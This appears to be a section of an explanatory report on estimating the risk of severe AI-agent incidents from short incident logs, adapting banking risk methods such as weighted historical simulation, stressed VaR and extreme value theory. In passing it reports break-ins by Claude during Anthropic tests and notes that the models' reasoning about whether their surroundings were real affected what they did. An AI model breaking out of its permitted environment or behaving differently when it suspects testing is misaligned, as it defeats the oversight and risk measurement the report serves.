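Clustering across clients can distort an insurer's estimate even when its log contains many incidents. Suppose an insurer has 200 clients whose agents run on the same underlying model. Each week, each client has a 1% chance of a severe incident of its own, and there is a 1% chance that the shared model fails and causes a severe incident at all 200 clients. Each client therefore has about a 2% chance of a severe incident in a given week, as in the original example.

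In 59% of years the shared failure does not happen. The insurer still records about 104 severe incidents in such a year, so its log looks informative even though it contains no example of the event that matters most. If each incident costs $1 million and we ignore ordinary losses, the 97.5% ES estimated from that year's weekly totals will typically be about $6 million. The true figure is about $84 million, because one shared failure costs $200 million.

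Trout and colleagues describe the failure of one model as a correlated shock across thousands of policyholders. They report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that neither priced nor mentioned it. An insurer in that position may not know how many of its clients depend on the same model. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) quotes a related concern from the insurance broker Aon, that insurers may be able to absorb one client's large loss but cannot easily price losses that hit many clients through one AI provider. Such a failure can also happen without an outside trigger, for example when an update makes the model worse at one kind of request for every business that uses it.

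Otherwise independent clients can also start to fail together without a shared fault. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, this happens when agents defer more to one another under stress. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) notes that there is no loss history yet from which to estimate the strength of such links, and presents comparisons with cloud outages, software supply-chain failures and faulty model releases as the only alternative. Those comparisons help estimate how many customers one failure can reach, but are less useful for estimating how often an AI model will fail in this way.

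### What counts as one piece of evidence

The break-ins by Claude show how much a confidence interval depends on what we count as one event. The six runs in Anthropic's first review made up three incidents, which all stemmed from one misconfiguration. In the table, the estimated rate stays at 4.3 affected runs per 100,000, but we vary which events we treat as independent. We assume that future clusters would be the same size, on average, as those observed.

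| Independent unit | Number observed | Runs per unit | 95% interval, affected runs per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 6 | 1 | 1.6 to 9.3 |
| Incident | 3 | 2 | 0.9 to 12.4 |
| Misconfiguration | 1 | 6 | 0.1 to 23.7 |

The first interval is too narrow for almost any purpose, because four runs of the same test against the same company are almost one observation repeated. The second would suit a forecast that assumes the test machines will stay connected to the internet. Now that Anthropic knows about the fault, future risk depends mostly on how often similar faults arise, and the review contains only one example.

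The way people compile a log can also create or hide clusters. The grouping procedure used by Allmendinger and colleagues keeps two records separate when it is unclear whether they describe the same incident, because a wrong merger would erase an incident. This is sensible for a catalogue of harms, but duplicates usually have nearby dates, so any that remain look like a burst of incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out that some entries in the AI Incident Database combine several incidents. An analyst who counts each of these entries once will miss any cluster inside it.

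### Clustering, a trend or a wave of reports

A short log does not contain enough information to choose between these models. Suppose the firm's only four severe weeks all fall in the last quarter. They may be a burst that is now over, in which case the chance that next week is severe is 0.5%. Risk may instead have risen permanently after a change of AI model, in which case the best estimate is 4 in 13, or 31%. Or staff may have searched old records and entered each incident under the date they found it, in which case the real events are spread over several years.

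Nearly all of the apparent clustering in the self-driving incidents in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* came from press coverage. In the series dated by report, the variance was at least 12 times the mean. When the researchers dated incidents by when they happened, the monthly variance was 0.75 and the mean 0.62, a ratio of only 1.2, and the negative binomial fitted hardly better than the Poisson. The formula above gives a branching ratio of at least 0.71 for the first series and 0.09 for the second.

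The trend was downward when the researchers used report dates but upward when they used incident dates. After the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, news coverage pushed the media-based series up, while Cruise's collisions in California's mandatory records dropped to almost zero. The researchers considered a Hawkes model but decided that the data were too sparse to fit one reliably. They also tried to identify regimes, but two methods applied to the same incidents agreed only weakly on how to divide up the months.

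A trend can also look like clustering. Boumezoued and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between the number of attacks in one month and the next, and take it as a sign of dependence. But the yearly total in their log doubled from 1,310 in 2018 to 2,649 in 2022, and steady growth alone would produce a high correlation. *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* warns of the same problem, because the economic cycle can distort the estimated branching ratio for bankruptcies.

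If each log entry records the date of the event, the model version, the permissions in force and what led someone to find it, an analyst can at least check whether a burst began with an update or a search for incidents. Minor incidents are also common enough to test for clustering. The imaginary firm logs 40 a year, and if they were independent, the variance of its weekly counts would exceed 1.35 times the mean only about 5% of the time. A larger ratio would be evidence of clustering or a changing rate. The result may not apply to severe incidents if they have different causes.

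The objection is correct for severe incidents, since a year of data will rarely show how long their bursts last. But this doesn't justify returning to the simpler calculation, because treating weeks as independent is also an assumption about clustering, and it produces a lower upper bound than assuming any of the bursts considered here. An analyst who doesn't know how long bursts last can calculate the bound for several plausible lengths and see whether the decision changes.

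### When a model treats quiet periods as safe

Models of clustering can make quiet periods understate severe risk even more. After a long quiet period, the incident rate in a Hawkes model falls back to its background level, and a regime-switching model assigns a high probability to the calm state. Both then forecast less risk than the long-run average. Estimates that scale past losses by recent volatility tend to do the same.

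The lower forecast can be correct for the next week but badly wrong for the next year. The table compares the original example with the two clustered versions, using the true parameters for each.

| | Independent weeks | Bursts of four | Calm and dangerous periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a severe week, long-run | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Chance next week, after a quiet year | 2.0% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
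| Expected severe weeks per year, long-run | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Expected over the next year, after a quiet year | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

In the burst version, a quiet year cuts the risk for the next week by three-quarters but lowers the expected number of severe weeks over the next year by only 3%. The firm can reasonably use the reduced weekly risk to decide whether to run its agents next week. An insurer who multiplied that weekly risk by 52 to price an annual policy would expect 0.26 severe weeks instead of 1.00.

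These forecasts also assume that the model correctly represents why incidents cluster. In the Hackmageddon data, the standard Hawkes model has a background rate of 2.7 attacks a day, so that is its forecast after a long lull. When Boumezoued and colleagues include published vulnerabilities in the model, the forecast rises to about 4.4 a day, because new vulnerabilities keep appearing whether or not there have been recent attacks. Both models give a long-run average of about seven attacks a day, but the simpler one attributes too much of the clustering to contagion, so its forecast after a long lull is 39% lower.

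Incidents missing from the log can make a period look calmer than it was. A regime-switching model fitted only to the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database would treat many of the empty months as calm, although collisions continued throughout. If the log contains no severe incidents, a Hawkes model of severe incidents will estimate a background rate of zero and will have no data for estimating the branching ratio.

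## Choosing how far back to look and how to weight old incidents

A firm that has had a quiet year can look further back for severe incidents. In the 52-week example, where 2% of weeks are severe, a five-year window has only a 0.5% chance of containing no severe weeks if weeks are independent. If severe weeks come in bursts of four, that chance is about 27%, because five years contain only 1.3 bursts on average. The table also shows how far the average historical simulation estimate of the 97.5% ES falls below the true value.

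| Window | Quiet, independent weeks | Quiet, bursts of four | ES shortfall, independent weeks | ES shortfall, bursts of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks | 77% | 92% | 70% | 89% |
| 1 year | 35% | 76% | 29% | 69% |
| 2 years | 12% | 58% | 18% | 48% |
| 5 years | 0.5% | 27% | 8% | 25% |

The drawback of a longer window is that it includes more systems nobody runs any more. If the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles every four months, as Trout and colleagues estimate, a five-year window spans 15 doublings.

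Some banks tried to get the benefits of both short and long windows by using the larger of two VaR estimates, one from 100 days of data and one from 2,500. Gurrola-Perez and Murphy (2015) found this only partly satisfactory in *Filtered historical simulation Value-at-Risk models and their competitors*. Neither estimate can exceed the worst loss in its window, and some assets have no long history. The lack of history is a bigger problem for AI, since a model released in the past quarter has at most 13 weeks of records.

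### Giving recent weeks more weight

An analyst can also keep a long window and let old weeks count for less. Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw, in *The Best of Both Worlds*, do this with weights that shrink by a constant factor $\lambda$, a number below 1, for each period of age. In a window of $N$ periods, the $i$-th most recent gets the weight

$$w_i=\frac{(1-\lambda)\lambda^{i-1}}{1-\lambda^N}.$$

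The analyst sorts the losses from largest to smallest, as in historical simulation, and adds up their weights in that order. The 99% VaR is the loss at which the total reaches 1%.

Boudoukh and colleagues illustrate this with 100 days of returns and a $\lambda$ of 0.98. Two of the worst losses, 3.3% and 2.9%, happened within the last three days. The 95% VaR is 2.63% with exponential weights and 2.35% with equal weights. After 25 more days without a large loss, the exponential estimate falls to 2.34%, while the equal-weight estimate stays at 2.35%.

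Suppose the firm in the 52-week example weights the weeks in a long log with a half-life of 13 weeks (a $\lambda$ of about 0.948). It has just had its only severe week, which starts with a weight of 5.2%. The table shows the estimates, in thousands of dollars, as quiet weeks accumulate.

| Quiet weeks since the severe week | 99% VaR, equal weights | 99% VaR, exponential weights | 97.5% ES, equal weights | 97.5% ES, exponential weights |
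|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 772 | 1,000 |
| 26 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 772 | 524 |
| 31 | 1,000 | 10 | 772 | 404 |
| 51 | 1,000 | 10 | 772 | 145 |
| 52 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 139 |
| True value | 1,000 | 1,000 | 802 | 802 |

After about 31 quiet weeks, the severe week's weight falls below 1% and that week no longer affects the exponentially weighted VaR. Equal weights keep the week in the estimate for 52 weeks and then drop it all at once. Exponential weights make ES fall gradually, but VaR still falls in a single step, and sooner than it does with equal weights.

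Over the long run, the exponential VaR estimate would be $10,000 about half the time, compared with 35% for equal weights over a year. Exponential weighting also effectively leaves the firm with less data, since a frequency estimate with a 13-week half-life is about as noisy as one from 38 equally weighted weeks.

Exponential weights respond quickly to a large loss, however. Pritsker found that after the October 1987 crash, the exponential estimate jumped to the size of the crash, while the equal-weight estimate hardly moved. But neither estimate can rise after a day without a loss above the current VaR. In Pritsker's simulations of the British pound, even the faster of two exponential versions was at least 20% too low for five weeks or more on four occasions within two years. On one of these occasions, true VaR reached 70% above the estimate. The errors did fade sooner, with a correlation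 of about 0.1 between errors 50 trading days apart, compared with 0.5 for equal weights.

### Rescaling old losses to current conditions

Hull and White, in *Incorporating volatility updating into the historical simulation method for value-at-risk*, change the size of past losses instead of their weights. The analyst estimates how volatile the market was on each past day and how volatile it is now, then adjusts each past return $x_i$ by the ratio:

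$$x_i^{*}=x_i\,\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_i}.$$

A loss of 4 from a day with a volatility of 2 becomes 6 if volatility is now 3, or 2 if it is now 1. The adjusted loss can therefore be larger than any in the window, which is impossible with either kind of weighting. A common way to estimate volatility is

$$\sigma_t^2=\lambda\sigma_{t-1}^2+(1-\lambda)x_{t-1}^2.$$

Barone-Adesi, Giannopoulos and Vosper extended the idea to forecasts over several days with a method called *filtered historical simulation*. They fit a volatility model and divide each past return by that day's volatility to get standardised shocks. They then draw shocks at random to simulate thousands of possible paths, updating volatility after every draw. For one-day forecasts, this gives the same result as the Hull–White method.

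Pritsker tested filtered simulation under nearly ideal conditions, with the true volatility model known. With two years of daily data, the 99% VaR over ten days was too low about two-thirds of the time, by about 10% on average, and too high 28% of the time, by about 9%. The likely cause is the small sample. Two years contain 500 daily shocks, and about 4% of ten-day paths should include a shock more extreme than any of them. Pritsker calls these results preliminary and notes that the method's inventors found it overstated risk for some real portfolios.

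Rescaling relies on a fixed relationship between ordinary fluctuations and the worst losses. Gurrola-Perez and Murphy point out that volatility depends mostly on the middle of the distribution, while VaR depends on the tail. If the tail grows longer and the middle does not change, rescaling by volatility does not capture the added risk. *Using quantile time series and historical simulation to forecast financial risk* (2025) instead scales returns by an estimated tail quantile, but this method requires the relationship between VaR and ES to stay constant.

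The method fails in the 52-week example. Suppose a severe week follows a long run of ordinary ones, and the analyst estimates volatility with a 13-week half-life. Volatility rises from $10,000 before the severe week to $228,000 after it. The method therefore multiplies the $1 million loss by 22.8 and gives $22.8 million, although no week can cost more than $1 million. After a quiet year, volatility is constant, so the method leaves the $10,000 estimate unchanged. The method suits markets, where large moves usually come with more turbulence in general, but an AI incident such as a deleted database may follow an ordinary month.

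### How the methods performed on market data

The table compares how often losses exceeded a 99% VaR estimate, which should happen on 1% of days. Boudoukh and colleagues used an exchange rate, an oil price, a share index and a bond index from 1991 to 1997. Mercadier and Lardy (2023), in *Composite Value-at-Risk*, used 41 share indices, currencies and commodities from 1997 to 2021. They also measured how often a loss above the estimate came the day after another.

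| Method | Breach rate, Boudoukh and colleagues | Breach rate, Mercadier and Lardy | Breach rate on the day after a breach, Mercadier and Lardy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.26% | 1.54% | 6.7% |
| Exponential weights on losses | 1.32% to 1.73% | 1.33% | 2.8% |
| Rescaled losses (Hull–White) | not tested | 1.01% | 3.7% |
| Exponentially weighted volatility, normal distribution | 1.87% to 2.06% | not tested | not tested |

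The overall rates do not clearly favour exponential weights over equal ones. In the older study, the gap between 1.26% and 1.32% is three or four breaches in 5,652 observations. The methods differ much more on the day after a breach. With equal weights, losses exceeded the estimate again on that day more than four times as often as on an average day. Both alternatives reduced this excess but did not eliminate it.

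Gurrola-Perez and Murphy simulated the spread between two oil contracts, where a correct 99% VaR would have about ten breaches in 1,000 days. A model that weighted all days equally averaged 12.2 breaches, and a Hull–White model averaged 10.1. When volatility rose by half for 200 days, the averages were 13.0 and 9.6. When the correlation between the contracts fell by half, they were 17.6 and 16.5, because rescaling each price separately could not correct for a change in how the prices moved together. An insurer whose clients all switch to one AI model faces a similar change in how losses move together, and rescaling each client's losses separately would not reveal it.

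All these tests used hundreds or thousands of daily returns per asset. An AI log with one severe incident, or none, contains much less data for updating a risk estimate.

### Keeping past crises in the estimate

In 2009 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, addressed the problem of calm windows by requiring banks to also look at a crisis. Under this measure, called *stressed VaR*, a bank calculates what its current portfolio would have lost in a period of severe market stress, such as the year after Lehman Brothers failed. Löfdahl Grelsson notes that banks should not rescale these losses to today's volatility, because that would remove the stress the calculation is meant to preserve.

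Regulators have since moved towards stressed ES, which the textbook chapter *Historical Simulation and Extreme Value Theory* covers alongside stressed VaR. Under the Basel rules, a bank that lacks crisis data for some risks can calculate stressed ES for the risks with a long history. It then scales the result by the ratio, in recent data, of ES for all risks to ES for those with a long history. A firm with an old log of coding tasks and a new payments agent could try the same calculation. But if the recent data contain only minor losses, the ratio would not measure how much the payments agent adds to severe risk.

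The choice of crisis period affects the estimated risk. Cho and Korkas (2018), in *High-dimensional GARCH process segmentation with an application to Value-at-Risk*, used a statistical test to find the dates on which markets changed, instead of fixing a window length in advance. The 99% VaR for a portfolio of US shares and government bonds was 1.79% in the calm years from 2000 to 2007, 4.95% in the 12 months after Lehman's failure, and 5.39% in the worst six months or so.

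They then tested the estimate from each period against about 250 days ending in December 2016, when two or three breaches would be normal. The estimate from the calm period was breached eight times, the one from the 12-month crisis period once, and the one from the shorter crisis period never. Cho and Korkas favour the shorter period and accept that it is conservative. We can't tell from one ordinary year which crisis estimate would be right in the next crisis, but the test shows that an estimate from calm years can be too low even when there is no crisis.

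Clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade, need similar protection. They collect a deposit called margin from each side and would collect too little if they relied only on calm data. European Union rules gave them three options:

- add a buffer of at least 25% to the calculated margin, which they can use up temporarily when margin requirements rise sharply
- give at least 25% of the weight to observations from periods of stress
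- never let margin fall below the amount implied by volatility over the past ten years.

To see how these options would work on an AI log, suppose the firm has had a quiet year and its five-year log contains only one severe week, from three years ago. The "bad quarter" is the 13 weeks that include that week. A five-year floor replaces the ten-year one, and amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| Method | 99% VaR | 97.5% ES |
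|---|---|---|
| Last 52 weeks | 10 | 10 |
| Last 52 weeks plus a 25% buffer | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 75% weight on the last 52 weeks, 25% on the bad quarter | 1,000 | 772 |
| Last 52 weeks with a five-year floor | 10 | 162 |
| Bad quarter alone | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True value | 1,000 | 802 |

The percentage buffer is almost useless here because it adds 25% to an estimate that contains no severe loss. The five-year floor raises ES but not VaR, since the severe week is only one of 260, or less than 1%. Giving 25% of the weight to the bad quarter works well and produces the same result as keeping the severe week in the 52-week window. But the analyst has to choose which old weeks count as stressed, and a firm that has never had a severe incident would need an invented scenario instead.

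### Limits that loosen in calm periods

Limits that firms set from recent risk estimates tend to loosen in calm periods and tighten in crises, which regulators call *procyclicality*. Gurrola-Perez and Murphy measured it for a fixed position in an oil contract. The highest margin over the test period was 1.69 times the lowest with equal weights, and between 2.0 and 3.0 times the lowest with rescaled losses, depending on the version. The largest five-day increase in margin was 0.39% of the position's value with equal weights and 2.38% with a Hull–White model.

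The more responsive methods therefore require the most extra cash when cash is hardest to find. They also give the lowest margins in calm markets, which can make them commercially attractive. Gurrola-Perez and Murphy mention pressure on margin model designers to keep estimates low, and an insurer competing for clients with clean records would face the same pressure.

In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) propose a limit of this kind for AI agents. A company sets a target for the share of decisions that must be correct, which leaves an "error budget" of permitted failures. It gives the agents more autonomy while plenty of the budget remains and less as failures use it up. None of the paper's three empirical studies tests this rule.

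With a target of 99.9%, the imaginary firm could have 52 failures in 52,000 tasks. It had 40, so its budget would allow 12 more. The formula doesn't weight failures by severity, so a deleted database would use as much of the budget as a broken build. If the firm widened permissions after a quiet year, it might be responding to luck, because 35% of firms with the example's 2% weekly risk would have a quiet year. Telukunta and colleagues also call for human approval of high-consequence actions, which would limit the damage if that requirement stayed in place when none of the budget had been used.

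The alternative is to keep a permanent buffer, but this can be wasteful. In Cho and Korkas's data, the estimate from the worst six months was three times the estimate from the calm years. A bank that always held enough for the crisis would tie up the extra money for years at a time. Similarly, a company that always restricted its AI agents as if the worst quarter had just happened would lose much of the benefit of using them.

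This objection is persuasive against a large buffer on everything, but less so against a narrow, permanent limit on the worst outcomes, such as withholding permission to delete backups. The recent record contains enough minor incidents to guide limits on routine work, but too little data on severe ones to justify removing the safeguards against them.

### When use of AI is growing

Market data rarely involve growth as fast as AI's. Trout and colleagues' usage index grew 350% a year, slightly faster than doubling every six months. At that rate, most of the past year's incidents happened when there was far less activity than there will be in the year ahead.

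Suppose every run of an agent has the same chance of causing a severe incident, and the number of runs doubles every six months. At today's volume, the firm should expect 0.02 severe incidents a week. A year ago it had a quarter as many runs, so the past year contained only

$$\int_0^{52}2^{-t/26}\,dt\approx 28$$

weeks' worth of runs at today's volume. The expected number of severe incidents in that year was 0.56, and the chance of having none was 57%. The next year will contain about 113 weeks' worth of runs at today's volume. The expected number of severe incidents is 2.25, and the chance of at least one is 89%.

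A forecast that reuses last year's incident count is therefore a quarter of the correct figure on average, even if the log is complete and the agent has not changed. The analyst can correct this by dividing past incidents by past runs and multiplying by the runs expected next year. One severe incident last year then becomes a forecast of four. If there were none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 12 incidents for next year instead of three.

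Looking further back barely helps when use is growing this fast.

| Window | Runs, in weeks at today's volume | Quiet, growing use | Quiet, constant use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 28.1 | 57% | 35% |
| 2 years | 35.2 | 49% | 12% |
| 5 years | 37.5 | 47% | 0.5% |

Five years of logs contain only a third more runs than the latest year alone, and even an endless log would contain no more than about 37.5 weeks' worth of runs at the current rate. The five-year window, which looked reliable with constant use, is now quiet almost half the time.

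Assuming a constant rate of incidents per run may be too pessimistic. Incidents roughly doubled each year in Trout and colleagues' data. If that continued, next year's count would be about twice last year's, instead of the four times forecast under a constant rate per run. But the trend may not hold for severe incidents, so an analyst can calculate the forecast under both assumptions.

### When an old incident no longer matters

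After a successful fix, an old incident keeps the estimate too high until it leaves the window, which could take five years. A short window drops it sooner, and most of the remaining incidents come from the system now in use. This is a good reason to use short windows for minor incidents, since the imaginary firm logs about ten minor incidents in 13 weeks, enough to notice a large change after an update.

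For severe incidents, a short quiet spell is weak evidence that a fix worked. Suppose a successful fix would cut the weekly chance of a severe incident from 2% to 0.2%, and the firm initially thinks the fix is 50% likely to have worked. The chance of thirteen quiet weeks is 97% if the fix worked and 77% if it did nothing, so seeing them should raise the firm's estimate only to 56%. A full quiet year would raise it to 72%.

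Engineers can get better evidence by testing the fix directly. A firm can often recreate the conditions of an agent's failure and run the new version hundreds of times, which nobody can do with the crash of October 1987. If 300 replays produce no failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1%, at 95% confidence, on the chance of failure under those conditions. That limit applies to real use only if the agent behaves the same way there as in the replays. This is uncertain because, in the break-ins by Claude, the models' reasoning about whether their surroundings were real affected what they did.

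A successful fix removes only one cause. Suppose a firm had three severe incidents in five years, each with a different cause, and fixed all three causes. The firm can lower its estimate of the risk from those causes while keeping the incidents in its log as evidence of how often new causes arise, which was three times in 260 weeks, or about 1.2% a week. Deleting the incidents would give a rate of zero, but fixing old causes doesn't show that new ones will stop appearing.

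When a new model replaces an old one, some causes of past incidents disappear and others remain. A misconfigured test machine can cause incidents with any model that runs on it, while a tendency to misread one kind of error message may be specific to one version. The analyst can therefore record the likely cause of each severe incident and reduce that incident's weight when the cause changes, rather than every week.

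If the causes are unclear, the analyst can discount everything recorded under earlier models. Suppose the firm changes models every 13 weeks, and each change halves the weight of older evidence. A quiet year then counts as 13 + 6.5 + 3.25 + 1.6, or about 24 weeks, and the 95% upper bound on the weekly chance of a severe incident is 12%. The bound would be 5.6% if all 52 weeks counted fully and 21% if only the current model's 13 weeks counted. The factor of one half is a judgment, and a quiet log contains no severe incidents to check it against.

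## Estimating losses larger than any in the log

Historical simulation cannot return a loss above the largest one in the log, however it weights old incidents. Suppose an insurer has pooled 200 incident losses from clients who run AI agents and wants the 99.9% VaR of a single incident, which is the loss that one incident in a thousand exceeds. Since 99.9% of 200 is 199.8, the estimate is the largest loss on record. If the losses are independent and come from one distribution, the chance that all 200 fall below the true value, making the estimate too low, is $0.999^{200}$, or about 82%.

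The largest loss in the log will also probably be exceeded eventually. The largest of the first 400 losses is as likely to be among the second 200 as the first 200, so there is an even chance that the next 200 incidents include one worse than any in the log.

*Extreme value theory* is the branch of statistics used to estimate the chance of losses larger than any yet recorded. The estimate is based on how quickly large losses become rarer as their size increases.

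### Peaks over threshold

The usual method is called *peaks over threshold*. The analyst first picks a high threshold $u$ and keeps only the losses above it, the *exceedances*. By a theorem that Pickands, Balkema and de Haan proved in the 1970s, the amounts by which losses exceed a high enough threshold approximately follow one family of curves, for nearly all the continuous distributions in common use. This family is the *generalized Pareto distribution*:

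$$\Pr(X-u\le x\mid X>u)=1-\left(1+\frac{\xi x}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale $\beta$ sets the typical size of the excess. The shape $\xi$ determines how slowly the probability falls as losses grow, and a higher value means a heavier tail. When $\xi$ is positive, it is one divided by the tail index used earlier for share prices, so the average US share, with a tail index of 3.31, has a $\xi$ of about 0.3.

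The second step is to fit the curve, usually by finding the values of $\xi$ and $\beta$ that make the recorded exceedances most probable. The last step is to calculate the risk measures. If $n_u$ of the $n$ losses exceed the threshold, then

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha=u+\frac{\beta}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{n}{n_u}(1-\alpha)\right)^{-\xi}-1\right]$$

and, for $\xi$ below 1,

$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha+\beta-\xi u}{1-\xi}.$$

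Suppose the insurer sets the threshold at $100,000, which 10 of its 200 losses exceed, and estimates a scale of $100,000. For the 99.9% level, the term in the inner brackets is 20 × 0.001, or 0.02. If $\xi$ is 0.2, then $0.02^{-0.2}$ is about 2.19, and the VaR is

$$100{,}000+\frac{100{,}000}{0.2}(2.19-1)\approx 693{,}000.$$

The table repeats the calculation for two heavier tails with the same threshold and scale.

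| | ξ = 0.2 | ξ = 0.8 | ξ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median exceedance | $174,000 | $193,000 | $208,000 |
| Largest of ten exceedances (median) | $459,000 | $1.1 million | $2.2 million |
| 99.9% VaR | $693,000 | $2.8 million | $9.1 million |
| Median loss beyond that VaR | $856,000 | $5.0 million | $20.9 million |
| 99.9% ES | $967,000 | $14.3 million | infinite |

The three tails look similar where the insurer has most of its data. Half of the exceedances would be below $174,000 with the lightest tail and below $208,000 with the heaviest. But when $\xi$ rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the VaR quadruples and the ES becomes almost 15 times as large.

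### What ten exceedances can show

In large samples, the standard error of the estimated shape is about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{n_u}$. With ten exceedances, the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.9 for an estimate of 0.2, and from about −0.3 to 1.9 for an estimate of 0.8. The formula is only rough for a sample this small, but with ten exceedances the insurer can hardly distinguish an ES of $1 million from one of $14 million. The insurer would need 324 exceedances to reduce the standard error to 0.1 at a $\xi$ of 0.8. If 5% of losses exceed the threshold, that takes about 6,500 incidents, or 162 years of records at 40 incidents a year. If the large losses come in bursts, the insurer needs even more, roughly in proportion to one over the extremal index.

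Lowering the threshold provides more data, but the curve may not fit the smaller losses. Raising it to $200,000 would leave only four or five losses above it. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026), which applies the method to training AI systems, describes this trade-off. One common rule is to keep the top 5% of losses. Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, report that this rule seems to work well for financial losses.

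Analysts have no general result for deciding when a threshold is high enough, as Lam and Mottet (2015) point out in *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models*. They consider 2,156 Danish fire losses from 1980 to 1990, each above one million kroner. An insurer pricing a contract that pays only for losses above 50 million kroner would find just seven such losses among them.

Lam and Mottet's alternative to fitting a tail is to consider every tail whose density flattens out smoothly and joins up with the better-recorded part of the data, then report the worst result any of them can produce. That result can be very pessimistic, and the method covers only quantities with an upper limit, such as the payout on a capped policy. They recommend it for small samples, where they regard some pessimism as unavoidable.

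### When the average loss is infinite

The ES in the last column of the table is infinite. With a $\xi$ of 1, a loss ten times as large is about a tenth as likely. Losses between $10 million and $100 million then add about as much to the average as losses between $1 million and $10 million, and so does each further tenfold range, so the total grows without limit. With a $\xi$ of 0.5, a loss ten times as large is about a hundredth as likely, and the total is finite. VaR is finite in both cases.

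Every real log has a finite average, so a finite average does not rule out an infinite-mean model. Chen and Wang (2024) explain in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that under such a model the sample average tends to keep rising as data accumulate, instead of settling. They collected estimates of tail heaviness from many fields. The table converts some of them to $\xi$ and adds the US shares for comparison.

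| Kind of loss | Estimated ξ |
|---|---|
| US shares, on average | 0.3 |
| Earthquakes | 0.7 to 1.7 |
| Banks' operational losses | 0.8 to 1.4 |
| Cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta | 1.2 |
| Corporate fraud | 1.5 |
| Cyber incidents | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Nuclear accidents | 1.4 to 1.7 |

Chen and Wang chose these examples to show that infinite-mean models have practical uses, so they are not a guide to how common such tails are. In these examples, share prices, the source of most of the evidence on historical simulation, have a much lighter tail than many kinds of accident and crime. An AI incident such as a deleted database or a leaked customer file is more like an operational or cyber loss than a fall in share prices.

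### Why the average of a heavy-tailed log is usually too low

Even when the true mean is finite, the average of a heavy-tailed sample is usually below it. Cirillo and Taleb illustrate this with simulated losses between 100 and 100 million that follow a Pareto curve with a tail index of 0.8. The true mean is 5,940, but one sample of 1,000 losses averaged 3,516, about 60% of the true value. Across 1,000 such samples, the averages had a mean of 5,882, within 1% of the true mean.

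The cause is the same as in the 52-week example. Losses above about 560,000 account for 69% of the true mean, but a sample of 1,000 contains only one of them on average, and 37% of samples contain none. Those samples typically have an average of about 1,850, less than a third of the true mean. A few samples contain one or two enormous losses, and their averages are far enough above the true mean to offset the low ones. An insurer with one log is more likely to have a low average, and most AI logs would contain fewer than 1,000 losses.

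### Correcting for an upper limit on losses

An infinite ES is no use for setting a reserve, and no company can lose an infinite amount. Cirillo and Taleb therefore assume that losses have a distant upper limit $H$, such as the total value of the company. They transform each loss $Y$ above the threshold $u$ into

$$Z=u-H\ln\!\left(\frac{H-Y}{H-u}\right).$$

The transformation barely changes losses far below $H$. With the insurer's threshold of $100,000, a $1 million loss at a company worth $1 billion becomes about $1,000,500. But as a loss approaches $H$, the transformed value goes to infinity, so the analyst can fit an ordinary generalized Pareto distribution to $Z$ and convert the results back. The converted ES is always finite. In the simulated example, the method estimated the mean as 5,922, and the true mean was 5,940.

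If the insurer's example with a $\xi$ of 1.2 applied to one company's own losses, the 99.9% ES would be about $30 million for a company worth $100 million, $65 million for one worth $1 billion and $117 million for one worth $10 billion. A rough estimate of the company's worth, which limits its losses, is enough because multiplying it by ten only about doubles the ES. The VaR stays near $9 million in all three cases.

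Cirillo and Taleb applied the correction to published estimates for banks, with the limit set at 100 billion. In corporate finance, $\xi$ was above 1 and the uncorrected ES was infinite, so the original analysis had used the median loss beyond the VaR instead. The corrected ES was about ten times that median. Halving the limit to 50 billion reduced the corrected ES by 13%. In asset management, where $\xi$ was 0.85 and the uncorrected ES was finite, the correction lowered the ES by about a quarter.

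The correction does not make $\xi$ easier to estimate. The right limit $H$ depends on who bears the loss. A company's owners can lose no more than the company is worth, and an insurer pays no more than the policy limit, but the harm to outsiders can exceed both. A small company's AI agent could cause damage many times the company's value, so a regulator who used that value as $H$ would understate the risk to the public.

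### What banks learned from operational losses

Banks have already tried to estimate extreme losses from *operational risk*, which includes fraud, system failures and legal claims. The Basel II rules allowed them to use their own models, provided the capital they held covered total losses in all but one year in a thousand. In *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data*, Cope, Mignola and colleagues examined whether banks had enough data for this. They found many of the data problems insurmountable and proposed changing the rules.

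Shevchenko and Peters (2013), in *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II*, calculated that a bank would need 140,986 losses to estimate the 99.9% VaR of a single loss (the size that one loss in 1,000 exceeds) to within 10% directly from its records. With 1,000 losses, the margin of error would be larger than the estimate. They assumed a lognormal distribution, whose tail is lighter than any generalized Pareto tail with a positive $\xi$.

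The rules concerned a year's total losses, which are harder to estimate than a single loss. If a bank has ten losses a year, the worst year in a thousand corresponds roughly to the worst single loss in 10,000. Shevchenko and Peters put the data needed at about a million losses, or 100,000 years of records. In the insurer's example, moving from one incident in 1,000 to one in 10,000 would raise the VaR from $693,000 to $1.3 million if $\xi$ is 0.2, and from $2.8 million to $18 million if $\xi$ is 0.8.

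Fitting a curve needs far less data, but the analyst has to choose the right one. Opdyke (2016), in *Fast, Accurate, Straightforward Extreme Quantiles of Compound Loss Distributions*, notes that statistical tests often pick the wrong distribution for losses like these, because the data are scarce and mix different kinds of event. Even with the right distribution, the upper end of a 95% interval is often several times the estimate. By 2016, regulators had proposed replacing the banks' models with a simpler formula, which specialists in operational risk strongly criticised.

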